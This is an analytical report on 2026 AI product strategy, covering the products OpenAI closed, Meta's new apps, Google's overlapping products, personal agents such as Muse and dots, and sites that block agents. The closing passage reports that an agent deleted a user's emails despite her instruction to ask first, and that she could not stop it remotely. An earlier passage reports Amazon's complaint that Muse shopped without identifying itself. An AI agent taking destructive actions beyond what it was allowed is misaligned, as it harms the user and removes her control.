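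Sora also shows how misleading early success can be. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, so it would have passed almost any test based on its first week, but its iPhone downloads were already falling in the second month. To judge whether the app would last, a firm needed to track whether users came back.

#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of OpenAI say that closing failures quickly is part of the strategy of launching many products. Nobody at the company knew in November 2022 that ChatGPT would succeed, and they would not have found out without releasing it. Defenders argue that critics who list the closed products leave out ChatGPT and Codex, which came from the same willingness to try things. Altman promised similar speed with Sora in October 2025, writing that OpenAI would take feedback "and try to fix the missteps very quickly".

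The reply is partly right. OpenAI announced Sora's closure within six months of launching the app, whereas Google kept Stadia running for more than three years. The number of failures also doesn't prove the strategy was bad, since even a sound strategy sometimes produces several failures in a row. OpenAI released and then closed only three of the products in the table: Sora, Atlas and Instant Checkout.

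But the method also requires a firm to start with cheap trials and to decide in advance what would count as failure. OpenAI signed up Disney after Sora's iPhone downloads had begun to fall, and Simo was still praising Sora in public seven weeks before its end. Pressure from Anthropic seems to have settled the matter, since the weak numbers had been visible for months. The retreat also affected partners. Disney's billion-dollar agreement fell through in just over three months, which gives the studio reason to be careful about the next one.

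### Whether the range has widened again

OpenAI kept starting new things. In April 2026, weeks after Simo's warning about side quests, it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. The Information reported that Altman also denied rumours that he would close the hardware operation.

eWeek compared OpenAI's recent decisions and found that by late August the company was supporting fewer stand-alone products but had kept its larger ambitions. It was still working on its own chips, data centres, consumer devices and humanoid robots, and possibly on brain-computer interfaces. Business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue for the first time in July. Most of the new effort was therefore going into expensive long-term projects, and there were few quick consumer launches like those of 2025.

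The device is the main exception, because it is expensive and meant for consumers. It also matters more to the contest over defaults than Sora did, because if people buy it, OpenAI will be able to reach them without going through Apple's or Google's software.

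## Meta's and Google's many products, 2026

Meta's launches in 2026 are a better test of launching many products than OpenAI's were, because most of the new apps are small and a large advertising business pays for them. On December 1, Hutchinson (2026) counted twelve new apps for the year in *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*. The twelfth, IRL, is an app for finding local events. It isn't out yet, but Meta has listed it in Apple's App Store with a release date of April 27, 2027, according to MacRumors' *Meta Working on New 'IRL' Social App* (2026).

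### What Meta released

| App | Purpose | What it builds on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instants | Sending photos that disappear | Instagram | Launched in May |
| Forum | Discussion in groups | Facebook Groups | In testing since May |
| Pocket | Making small games from a written prompt | Gizmo, an app whose team Meta hired | In the US since August |
| Seller | Managing sales | Facebook Marketplace | On US iPhones since July |
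| Waddle World | An AI pet for children | No existing Meta product | Philippines only in October |
| Style Sketch | Suggesting outfits from the user's own clothes | No existing Meta product | Launched in October |
| Direct | Messaging | Instagram | Announced in November |
| IRL | Finding local events | Event posts on Facebook and Instagram | Due in April 2027 |

Five of these eight turn something that Facebook or Instagram already does into a separate app. They are cheap to launch because the accounts, content and servers already exist. Forum, for example, didn't have to start as an empty discussion site. *Meta's Forum* (Kata, 2026) explains that it brings over a person's groups and profile, and that whatever they post there also appears in their Facebook groups.

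Instants has the most public data. Meta released it as a separate app on April 23, although Instagram could already send disappearing photos, according to Android Authority's *Social media giant spins off new app for disappearing photos* (2026). The full launch followed on May 13. Appfigures estimated 4 million downloads by the end of May, but daily downloads fell quickly after the launch, according to Ariel's *Can Instagram Beat Snapchat at Its Own Game with This New App?* (2026). Snapchat, the app Instants most resembles, had about as many downloads in India alone over the same 19 days.

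Martinez reports in *Instagram Instants, the new app, reaches 5 million downloads in 5 days* that another tracker, AppMagic, estimated 5 million downloads in five days. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and they also differ on Brazil's share of downloads, which was 17% in Appfigures' data and 5% in AppMagic's. Even the higher total is only 0.25% of the 2 billion people who open Instagram each day. People can also send Instants from inside Instagram, so downloads understate use of the feature. Neither estimate shows how many people kept the app.

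Kuo (2026) reported that Meta released Forum, an app for Facebook Groups, in May without an announcement (*Meta Platforms Quietly Releases New App for Facebook Groups*). A Meta spokesperson told Kuo that the company tests "lots of new products publicly" to see what people find useful. Meta added features to Forum in late September but still described it as an app "we're exploring" (announcement collected in Releasebot, *Facebook Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

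Seller gives people who sell on Facebook Marketplace a single inbox, AI-written listings and a view of their stock, according to Telecompaper's *Meta launches new purpose-built app for Facebook Marketplace sellers* (2026). People list 430 million items on Marketplace each month, according to The News International's *Meta launches 'Seller' app for Facebook Marketplace merchants* (2026). A small number of busy sellers could account for many of those listings, so the app may be worth keeping even if few people use it.

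Pocket turns a written prompt into a small interactive game, which Meta calls a gizmo, and shows other people's gizmos in a scrolling feed. TechRepublic's *Vibe Coding Goes Mainstream* describes how users can change the original prompt, add music or make their own version of someone else's game. Pocket is poor evidence that AI has made apps cheap to build, because Meta hired the team that had spent about two years building an app called Gizmo and licensed its technology. Gizmo closed on the day Pocket opened to Americans. *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Business Insider tried both apps and found them almost identical.

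Waddle World and Style Sketch are better candidates. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, connects them with Meta's use of its own AI models to write app code. Waddle World gives children a virtual pet that remembers what they tell it, and it collects data including the user's location and contact details. Releasing it only in the Philippines limits the damage if something goes wrong. But Meta told investors in July that it faced several US trials over harm to young people, scheduled for 2026, and a scandal over a children's AI app could cost it far more than the app did.

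In August, Channel Insider listed the AI bedtime-story reader as still in development, along with an app for betting on future events. Meta doesn't appear to have closed any of the eight apps in the table by early December. That isn't necessarily a good sign, since a strategy of launching many products depends on closing the failures. In his prepared remarks in July, Zuckerberg gave no user numbers for Instants, Forum or Seller and didn't say what would count as failure.

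### Testing on 3.6 billion people

Zuckerberg asked "can we build 50 new apps?" and answered that Meta should probably start with a few, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by mbideepdives in *Scale Without Sluggishness*. If each app had a 2% chance of success, 50 apps would give Meta a 64% chance of at least one hit, compared with 22% for 12 apps.

On Meta's July 2026 earnings call, he said the plan depended on building products faster and on Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each person sees and had spread Threads. Rivals will find the recommendation systems harder to match, because any company can buy a coding agent to build faster but very few have 3.6 billion daily users.

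Suppose Meta invites one in a thousand of those users, or 3.6 million people, to try a new app, and 2% install it. Meta would then have 72,000 users, enough to measure accurately how many come back after a month. A startup that paid $3 in advertising for each installation would spend $216,000 to get the same number.

Meta's main cost is the revenue from the advertisements it could have shown instead. Its apps earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter, or about 18 cents per daily user per day. If a person sees 50 advertisements a day, each is worth about a third of a cent, and giving up 3.6 million of them costs Meta roughly $13,000. The $3, the 2% and the 50 are invented, but Meta would still have a large advantage if they were somewhat inaccurate.

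If a tenth of the 72,000 still use the app after a month, Meta can look at what those 7,200 people watch, join and buy, and invite similar people next. If 6% of the new group install the app instead of 2%, the same number of invitations brings in three times as many users. Zuckerberg didn't describe the process in this detail, but Meta chooses advertisements in much the same way. A startup can use that targeting too, but it has to pay Meta for it.

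Cheap promotion does not lower the cost of compute, however. Zuckerberg said other companies were offering to buy Meta's compute for well above what Meta had paid. A game made in Pocket uses chips that Meta could rent out. OpenAI had the same problem with Sora, although a small game should need far less computing than a video. Instants, Forum and Direct mostly avoid this cost.

Invitations can also make an app look more popular than it is, because someone who taps one out of curiosity may never open the app again. The sharp drop in Instants' downloads after its launch is consistent with this. Ariel concludes that Instagram can produce a launch, but building a daily habit like Snapchat's takes much longer.

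#### Threads as the model

Threads is Meta's best evidence that its reach can help sustain a product as well as launch one. Threads signed up 100 million people in its first five days in July 2023, but Zuckerberg told staff later that month that more than half of them had stopped using it. Meta kept improving Threads and promoting it inside Instagram. By October 2025 it had passed 150 million daily users, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025).

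A firm that judged Threads by its first month might have closed it, which is a reason not to write off Instants yet. But Threads was useful on the first day because people could bring their Instagram accounts and follow the same people. It also launched when many Twitter users were unhappy with the changes Elon Musk had made since buying it and were looking for an alternative. Seller has no such opening, because there is no sign that eBay's sellers want to leave in large numbers.

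### The apps Meta closed before 2025

Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, has been releasing separate apps for more than a decade. Most of them closed within three years.

| App | Purpose | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Reading news and Facebook posts | February 2014 | July 2016 |
| Slingshot | Sending photos that disappear | June 2014 | December 2015 |
| Groups | Facebook Groups | 2014 | 2017 |
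| Direct (first version) | Instagram messages | December 2017 | Mid-2019 |
| Lasso | Short videos, like TikTok | November 2018 | July 2020 |
| Threads from Instagram | Messaging close friends | October 2019 | December 2021 |
| Hobbi | Sharing photos of hobbies | February 2020 | July 2020 |

Three of the 2026 apps repeat ideas from this list. Instants resembles Slingshot, Forum does much the same as Groups, and Direct has the same name as its predecessor. Meta never explained in detail why it closed Groups, according to PPC Land (2026). It likely did so because people could already do the same thing in the main Facebook app, so a separate app gave them little. The same is true of Instants and Forum.

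Messenger, the most successful of Meta's separated apps, avoided this problem because Facebook took messaging out of its main phone app in 2014, so anyone who wanted to read their messages in an app had to install Messenger. Messenger passed a billion monthly users two years later. Meta can therefore use its reach to establish a separate app when people have no alternative, but forcing them to install one annoys them, and Meta can't do that for fifty apps.

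Hobbi came from the New Product Experimentation team, which Facebook set up in 2019 to release small apps quickly and close the ones people didn't like. Meta later disbanded the team. It had released a lot of apps and none became a hit, which weakens the idea that building costs held Meta back. But a dozen or two failures are too few to show that 50 or 100 launches would also fail.

### Google's overlapping products

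Most of Meta's new apps do different jobs, while several of Google's AI products overlap. By the end of 2025, someone planning a holiday could ask the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search or the Gemini panel in Chrome. Many phones and smart speakers still ran the older Google Assistant, because Google had delayed completing the move to Gemini until 2026. For AI help with writing software, a programmer could choose among Google's Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, Jules, Firebase Studio and Antigravity.

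In 2026 Google added Gemini Spark, a personal agent (an assistant that works in the background across a person's accounts). Siegler thinks Google should have built Muse, Meta's personal agent, and that Spark isn't breaking through in the same way. He blames "internal chaos and confusion", which he says led Google to announce products at its developer conference that weren't ready. One of his newsletter's headlines, presumably joking about the numbers, was "Google Announces Their 16th Agent and 12th Gemini". He mainly criticises how Google organises its work and offers no evidence that the number of products has confused users, though a company that can't decide which team should build its agent will probably struggle to tell the public which agent to use.

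#### Closures

Google also has a reputation for shutting down products and services, and the website Killed by Google lists roughly 300 of them. Google+, a social network meant to compete with Facebook, lasted from 2011 to 2019, and Inbox, an alternative way to read Gmail, lasted from 2014 to 2019. The company replaced its messaging products so often that few people knew which one to use.

One of those messaging products, Allo, is an early example of the strategy Meta follows with WhatsApp, which is to put an assistant inside a messaging app. When Google released Allo in September 2016, it was the first product to include Google Assistant, which could join a chat to suggest a restaurant or look something up. Few people moved their conversations to Allo, so almost nobody used the assistant there. Google stopped investing in the app in 2018 and closed it in March 2019. WhatsApp already had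 billions of users when Meta added Meta AI to it.

#### Experiments that worked

Google's best argument for launching many products is how many of its important ones began as experiments. NotebookLM, which answers questions using only the documents a user gives it, started in 2023 as a small project in Google Labs, the company's home for early products. It drew wide attention in September 2024, when Google added Audio Overviews, in which two synthetic voices discuss the user's documents as if on a podcast. A month later Google dropped the "experimental" label and said more than 80,000 organisations were using NotebookLM.

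The two largest successes are less obvious because they no longer look like separate products. AI Overviews began in Labs in May 2023 as an opt-in feature, and Google made it part of ordinary Search in the United States a year later. AI Mode went from Labs to ordinary Search in the United States in about two months in 2025, and now has more than a billion monthly users. People could find both through the search box they already used.

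Labs has worked partly because it keeps experiments away from the main product. People who sign up for an experiment expect it to change or disappear, so closing one does less harm to Google's reputation than closing Stadia did. They are also unusually keen, so their behavior is a poor guide to what everyone else will do. Google has often tried an idea on volunteers and then moved it into Search, whereas most of Meta's 2026 apps started inside Facebook or Instagram and then became separate apps.

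### Does breadth help either firm become the default?

One reason to launch many products is that they give a firm more ways to put its assistant in front of people. Forum has an AI tab called Ask, which answers questions using discussions in Facebook Groups. Seller uses AI to write listings. Hutchinson sees Waddle World as a way to get people comfortable with AI tools, starting very young. In August, Meta connected its Meta AI Mac app to Google Workspace so that it can read a user's work email and calendar, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). That gives people a use for Meta AI during the workday, when they are less likely to be in WhatsApp.

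So far there is little evidence of this at Meta. If Instants had 5 million regular users and all of them started using Meta AI, they would make up about 0.14% of Meta's daily audience. A new app has to be nearly as large as Threads to have much effect on which assistant people use. Zuckerberg said the number of people using Meta AI each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it around a new model, and that people used it most on WhatsApp. The growth probably owes more to a better assistant inside existing apps than to any of the new apps. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors that Meta's distribution should let it offer useful AI products even if its models weren't among the best, but Copilot and the older version of Meta AI are reasons to doubt that.

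A person who uses Ask may also never think of it as Meta AI. If they learn only that Forum gives good advice about houseplants, they have no more reason than before to ask Meta AI about a tax form. New entry points help a firm become the default only when they lead people back to the same assistant, preferably one that remembers them.

The other answer is that a wide range of products makes it harder for people to know which one to open. MIDiA Research's *Instagram Instants hint at Meta's changing aspirations* (2026) lists about ten features that already compete for attention inside Instagram. MIDiA, a market-research firm, accepts that adding features has worked well for Meta, but warns of "strategic drift" if the company keeps making minor changes to its social apps while it waits for AI to pay off. The firm also says that more than 80% of people under 35 are trying to cut their screen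 time, which leaves less room for new products.

Meta's products have also begun to overlap. On November 5, less than a month before IRL appeared in the App Store, WhatsApp introduced a central page for organising events, according to Releasebot's *Meta Release Notes* (2026). WhatsApp's page is for invitations among friends and IRL is for finding concerts and markets, but Meta will have to explain the difference to users. Direct is another place to send messages, alongside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's own inbox.

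Overlap should do more harm when the products are assistants, because the company wants people to open one of them without thinking. OpenAI avoided this problem for years, when "ask ChatGPT" described everything a consumer could do with its technology. Google's users have to choose between Gemini and AI Mode, and in 2025 a question asked in one didn't show up in the other's history.

Even so, the evidence that Google has lost users because the differences between its products are unclear is weak. Google's own count of Gemini's monthly users rose from about 650 million in November 2025 to about 900 million in May 2026, while the company was adding products. Gemini's share of daily app users in the United States fell during 2026, but much of the drop came from Claude's growth. AI Mode may draw people away from the Gemini app, but they are still using a Google product. The overlap matters more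 for an assistant that has to build up a history of its user, because two products that each hold half of someone's plans are less useful than one that holds them all.

Google's experience suggests that experiments help most when the successful ones end up inside a product people already open every day. Meta has tried the reverse with most of its small apps, and of those that started from one of its existing networks, only Threads and Messenger have become large. Its biggest new success of 2026 was Muse, which it promoted heavily instead of quietly testing as a small app. According to Siegler, Muse was still the most popular app in the App Store a month after its launch. Meta now has the same problem as Google, because people can ask either Muse or Meta AI for help, and Meta's AI models are also called Muse.

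## Personal agents and the fight for the phone, June to December 2026

Meta AI can tell someone how to claim a refund for a cancelled train, while Muse, Meta's personal agent, can open the train company's website and fill in the form. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with agents it calls dots. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot can help someone draft a reply to a colleague's email, while an agent could in theory read the email, work out the answer and send it.

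### From answers to actions

Siri could send texts and set timers in 2011, but only through actions that programmers had built in advance. A language model can attempt a task on almost any website, though a long task gives it many chances to fail. If a booking takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its bookings, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. A moderate improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore turn an agent from a curiosity into something people would use every week.

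Agents also reopened the contest to be the default assistant, which ChatGPT had been winning because people were used to it. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, argues that ChatGPT's leading status "will have to be earned again" as people move from talking to AI to giving it tasks. Few people are used to handing errands to any program yet, so Meta doesn't have to change an existing habit.

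Siegler thinks agents can also get past the "blank page" problem that held back Alexa, where users have to think of what to ask, because agents can start the conversation themselves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

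### Why an agent is harder to replace than a chat window

A user who leaves an agent loses its connections, its permissions and the jobs it was doing, as well as the stored information about them that they would also lose by leaving a chatbot.

Suppose a person has connected Muse to their email, calendar, password manager and a payment service. They let it read their email but not send any without asking, and it is watching flat listings, a broadband bill and the price of a flight. To switch to a dot, they would have to connect the four accounts, set the permissions and describe the three jobs again. That might take an hour, and they would have to do it before finding out whether the dot was any better.

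Using two agents is riskier than using two chatbots. If an airline cancels a flight and two agents see the email, both may book a replacement. A careful person will let only one act, which favours whichever agent they set up first.

Users can still switch agents, because their email and bank accounts belong to them and stay where they are. They can also try a second agent by giving it read-only access. These products are a few months old, so nobody has good evidence yet on how often people switch.

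OpenAI starts with an advantage among people who already use ChatGPT. Its agents, called dots, can draw on what ChatGPT remembers about a user's work, so the user doesn't have to brief a separate app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

### Siri AI

Apple entered the contest using OpenAI's models. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would offer to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, and the feature reached iPhones that December. Bloomberg reported that neither company was paying the other. The arrangement gave OpenAI a place on the iPhone and let Apple offer answers that Siri couldn't give.

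Apple had also promised in 2024 that Siri would soon use a person's messages and emails to carry out tasks in their apps, but in March 2025 it postponed these features. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini.

Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, so Google still pays Apple far more than it would receive. The search deal also puts Google's page and advertisements in front of Safari users, while people who ask Siri a question see only Siri.

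Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026 as part of iOS 27, at no charge beyond the price of the device. People reach it through the side button or a new app, which sends questions to Siri unless the user switches to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple doesn't appear to have published user numbers. It said in January that 2.5 billion of its devices were in use, but Siri AI works only on recent devices whose owners have turned on the beta.

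Siri AI can find things in a person's messages and email, but Fried says it isn't really an agent yet. Siegler calls it better than the old Siri but "no Muse or Dots". He still takes Apple seriously because Siri AI comes installed on its devices. He says Kantrowitz considers Apple the dark horse of the race.

#### What became of Extensions

Before June, Bloomberg reported that iOS 27 would include Extensions, a setting that would let several companies' assistants work through Siri as ChatGPT does. Pritchard (2026) noted in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that Apple left Extensions out of its June announcements, though much of the coverage treated its inclusion in iOS 27 as settled.

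Apple had built at least part of it. In September, someone posting as "pdfu" found the code in private frameworks, parts of Apple's software that outside developers can't use. One mechanism, Model Delegation, would let Claude appear in Siri the way ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). A hidden Settings page would let people choose which company's model Siri uses for writing tools and for making images, according to TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri*.

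Apple doesn't appear to have opened any of this to the public by early December. For now, iPhone owners can choose only between Siri and ChatGPT, in an app that starts with Siri.

Extensions might not change the default much even if Apple released it. The side button would presumably still open Siri, which would pass some requests to Claude or another model. Anthropic would gain users that way, but Apple would decide which requests to pass on and how much of the owner's data to include.

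### Muse

Muse is free for most of what people want to do with it, and it is available in its own app, on the web and through WhatsApp. It is limited to people aged 18 and over and was at first available only in the United States, where WhatsApp is a weaker channel than in most countries. Meta said in 2024 that WhatsApp had 100 million monthly users in the US, but many people there text through the app that came with their phone. That probably explains why Meta also built a separate app. According to Siegler, the Muse app stayed at the top of the App Store longer than Sora, which held that spot for only a few days.

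Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that can send an email, book travel, and take on longer jobs such as selling a car or lowering a bill. It can also turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a shopping list. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) lists Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify among the services the agent connects to. At the end of September, Meta added tools that small businesses use.

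Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers with a browser that the user can watch. This lets Muse keep working after the user closes the app. An agent that ran only on the phone would struggle to do that, because iPhones suspend most apps soon after the user leaves them.

Muse's free tier allows 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A token is about four characters of text. If the allowance counts everything the model reads, and a task takes 50 steps with 40,000 tokens of web pages and notes to read at each step, then each task uses 2 million tokens and the free tier covers about 50 tasks a week. Paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the "vast majority" of users won't need them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts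 Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

On October 21, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day (Associated Press report in WGAU's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). That means roughly one in thirty adults in the two countries had set it up, and about 2.5 million people used it on a given day.

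A 25% daily rate is high for a count that includes everyone who ever signed up, but all of them had joined in the previous six weeks, when curiosity was strongest. Zuckerberg also didn't define use, so it is unclear whether someone counts if Muse checks eBay listings for them but they never open the app.

### Dots

OpenAI first released dots on September 29 to people on ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and to business and enterprise customers. It tested them with some Plus subscribers in November and released them to everyone on the $20 Plus plan worldwide on December 2. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, so most still can't use dots.

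The first version of dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Like Muse, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and it can also use Codex and ChatGPT Work to write software and prepare documents. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel, budgeting and debugging among a dot's tasks, and quotes Altman comparing it to a "high agency engineer" or a chief of staff. This pitch is more technical than Meta's. The December examples were closer to everyday life, such as checking flat listings against a budget.

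Keverenge says people who only want an agent to watch eBay or flag missed emails can get that free from Muse, where it is available. The paid product has to be better at something else, or more convenient because it is already inside ChatGPT. Its tab there lists what the dot is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished.

OpenAI is also moving dots into channels it doesn't own. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), American Pro subscribers could text their dot from October 28 through Apple's iMessage or RCS, the newer standard for text messages on Android. The dot can text only its owner and can't see their other conversations. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address, so that people can copy it on emails about when to meet. WhatsApp would be the obvious channel in most of the world, but Meta changed WhatsApp's terms in January 2026 to keep out rival general-purpose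 assistants, and regulators have challenged that rule.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how many people use dots.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the startups

Google was in the best position to build a personal agent. It runs the Gmail and Calendar accounts that Muse needs permission to read, and it controls Android. But its agent, Gemini Spark, was still in beta in mid-October.

Microsoft included an agent called Autopilot in its new Copilot app. Siegler likes the name but doubts whether Microsoft's strength in offices will help it with consumers, and wonders whether people will instead bring their own assistant to work.

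Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models as Alexa+, which it announced in February 2025. Alexa+ comes with a Prime membership and costs $19.99 a month without one. In 2026 Amazon combined Alexa with Rufus, its shopping assistant. Amazon controls the store, so its assistant can buy things there without another company's permission.

Two startups, Instinct and Town, had won early admirers among venture investors before Meta and OpenAI launched their agents. Siegler suggests that Apple might buy Instinct to make up for what Siri AI can't do, which would give Instinct the distribution it lacks. He also asks where Anthropic is, since it sold agents for coding and office work but had no equivalent of Muse.

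None of these firms appears to have published a count of its agent's users that would compare with Meta's 10 million accounts.

### Rebooking a trip, step by step

Suppose an airline emails on Thursday night to cancel a passenger's Friday morning flight from Boston to Chicago. The passenger has a lunch meeting, a hotel room and a dinner reservation in Chicago, and has told their agent to look after the trip.

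| Step | What the agent needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cancellation email | Permission to read email | The email provider |
| Check the next day's meetings | Permission to read the calendar | The calendar provider |
| Log in to the airline's site | A saved password, and perhaps a code sent by text | The airline or the phone's maker |
| Book a new flight and pay any extra fare | A payment method and the owner's approval | The airline or the card issuer |
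| Change the hotel booking | Another password | The hotel or booking site |
| Move the dinner reservation | Access to a restaurant-booking account | The booking site |
| Tell the lunch guest | Permission to send email, and the owner's approval | The email provider |

Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, so the passenger would have to respond at least twice. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can cover a single task, service or transaction, or a fixed period. The passenger could let Muse change only this trip, and only until Saturday. Dots also ask before every purchase. With permission, they can fill in passwords saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager.

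The code sent by text is a difficult step for anyone except Apple. iPhones don't let other companies' apps read text messages, so Muse would have to ask the passenger, who may be asleep, to type in the code. Apple could let Siri read it. But Siri AI isn't ready to complete the booking, so Apple doesn't have the best agent even though it has the best access to the phone.

A sensible agent would settle the flight first. If it moves the hotel and dinner to Saturday and the airline then blocks it, the passenger has new bookings in Chicago and no way to get there.

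### The sites that refuse agents

Amazon had objected to other companies' agents before Muse existed. Its terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to each site it visits. They also limit agents to the parts of the site that anyone can see without logging in, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), so an agent that follows the terms can't buy anything.

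Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, and Meta refused. Amazon had blocked Muse by September 20, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), published that day. People who sent Muse to Amazon got a message saying it was "in violation of Amazon's terms of use, which our customers have agreed to".

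TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports Amazon's complaint that Muse was capturing customers' login details and shopping without identifying itself as an agent. TechSpot thinks the complaint partly contradicts Meta's assurance that Muse can't see passwords. Both could be accurate, since customers would still be giving their passwords to Meta even if, as Meta says, it keeps them in secure storage that the AI model can't read.

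Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, and much of that comes from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle need not favour those sellers. Perplexity, an AI search company that Amazon sued over its shopping agent, said in a statement quoted by RetailWire that "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising."

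Amazon's concern about security may still be sincere, since a shop needs to tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password. An Amazon spokesman also told Forbes that companies offering to buy things from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Amazon's own conduct weakens that argument, because its Buy for Me feature buys things from other shops' sites, and CNBC reported in January 2026 that some small retailers had found their products on Amazon without having agreed to it.

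Kitson expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's sales, because people mostly use agents to research products and then do the buying themselves. Amazon loses little by refusing agents now, and would lose more once customers had grown used to them. RetailWire reported in March that Amazon was blocking dozens of agents, including ChatGPT.

#### What the Perplexity ruling leaves open

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and placed orders for them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, but higher courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order.

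*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law. The court held that the law concerns access by a person and that an AI agent is a tool, so the person who had entered Amazon's site was the customer, who was entitled to be there. The court gave weight to the fact that Comet sent what was on the customer's screen to Perplexity and received instructions in return, so the customer's own device made the connection to Amazon.

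Muse and dots instead run their browsers on computers in the cloud, so they connect to a shop's site from there and not from the customer's phone. A court that followed the same reasoning could decide that Meta, not the customer, had entered the site.

The ruling also did not give agents a right of access. Amazon can still block them by technical means or sue over violations of its terms of use. Sheridan and colleagues, whose law firm advises retailers, recommend that shops explicitly ban agents in their terms and improve their detection systems.

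#### Resy

The restaurant-booking service Resy threatens customers rather than their automated agents. Axios reports that it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Restaurants have good reason to dislike programs that grab popular tables the moment they become free, but the rule also covers someone who uses an agent only to move a dinner reservation by a day.

This may deter people more than Amazon's approach does. Few people will risk losing a Resy account and its bookings to save two minutes, whereas if Amazon turns away a customer's agent, the customer can still buy the kettle themselves a minute later.

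Sites that accept agents tend to have less to lose. Shopify earns more when its merchants sell more, whichever program the buyer uses. If Amazon keeps other agents out while Shopify's merchants let them in, those agents will be most useful outside the largest online shop, and people who want an agent to shop at Amazon will have to use Alexa.

### Who pays for the work

An agent that works while its owner is asleep can't show them advertisements, so Meta and OpenAI need another way to pay for it. Meta says Muse has no advertising and doesn't share conversations with its ad systems. Muse earns money from subscriptions, and Wang told Axios that Meta was looking at commerce, which would probably mean taking a share of purchases. Apple can recover the cost through the price of its devices.

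To compare these, the table assumes that an agent uses $6 of compute a month for a typical user. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would bring this down to $0.60 or less. The table also assumes that one user in twelve pays, about the same share as for ChatGPT, and that each of them pays $20 a month. A firm taking a cut of purchases is assumed to get 2%, and a device maker to earn $400 on a phone that lasts four years.

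| Way of paying | At $6 a month | At $0.60 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription: average profit per user each month | −$4.33 | $1.07 |
| Cut of purchases: monthly spending needed to cover costs | $300 | $30 |
| Device: share of the profit on a phone spent on compute | 72% | 7% |

The figures are invented, except for Zuckerberg's tenfold improvement and the one-in-twelve proportion, but they show how much depends on the cost of compute. If an agent costs $6 a month to run, few people would buy enough through it to cover that cost, and giving one to every iPhone owner would use up most of Apple's profit on their phones. At $0.60, all three methods could work. This may be one reason why Meta is willing to give Muse away now, and why Apple's assistant does less.

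Another problem with subscriptions is that the people who pay for them tend to use agents the most. On the day it launched dots, OpenAI lowered the usage limits for new customers on its $200 plan. A month later it reversed the cut and doubled the limits for the customers affected. OpenAI may have found more compute, or decided that looking less generous than Meta was too risky.

Taking a cut of purchases suits an agent that is free to use best, but it also gives the firm a reason to favor sellers who pay it. Meta uses Link, a Stripe payment service that gives Muse a single-use card number. In the United States, dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet.

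### Deleted emails and hidden instructions

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an early warning of what can go wrong with personal agents when she gave OpenClaw access to her email account. OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers, and it became popular at the start of 2026. Axios describes it deleting files from her Mac, but Yue wrote on X that it deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to check with her before doing anything. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

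Yue thought the size of her inbox was the cause. OpenClaw had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the program had to summarise its earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction to ask first existed only in that conversation, and it was missing from the summary.

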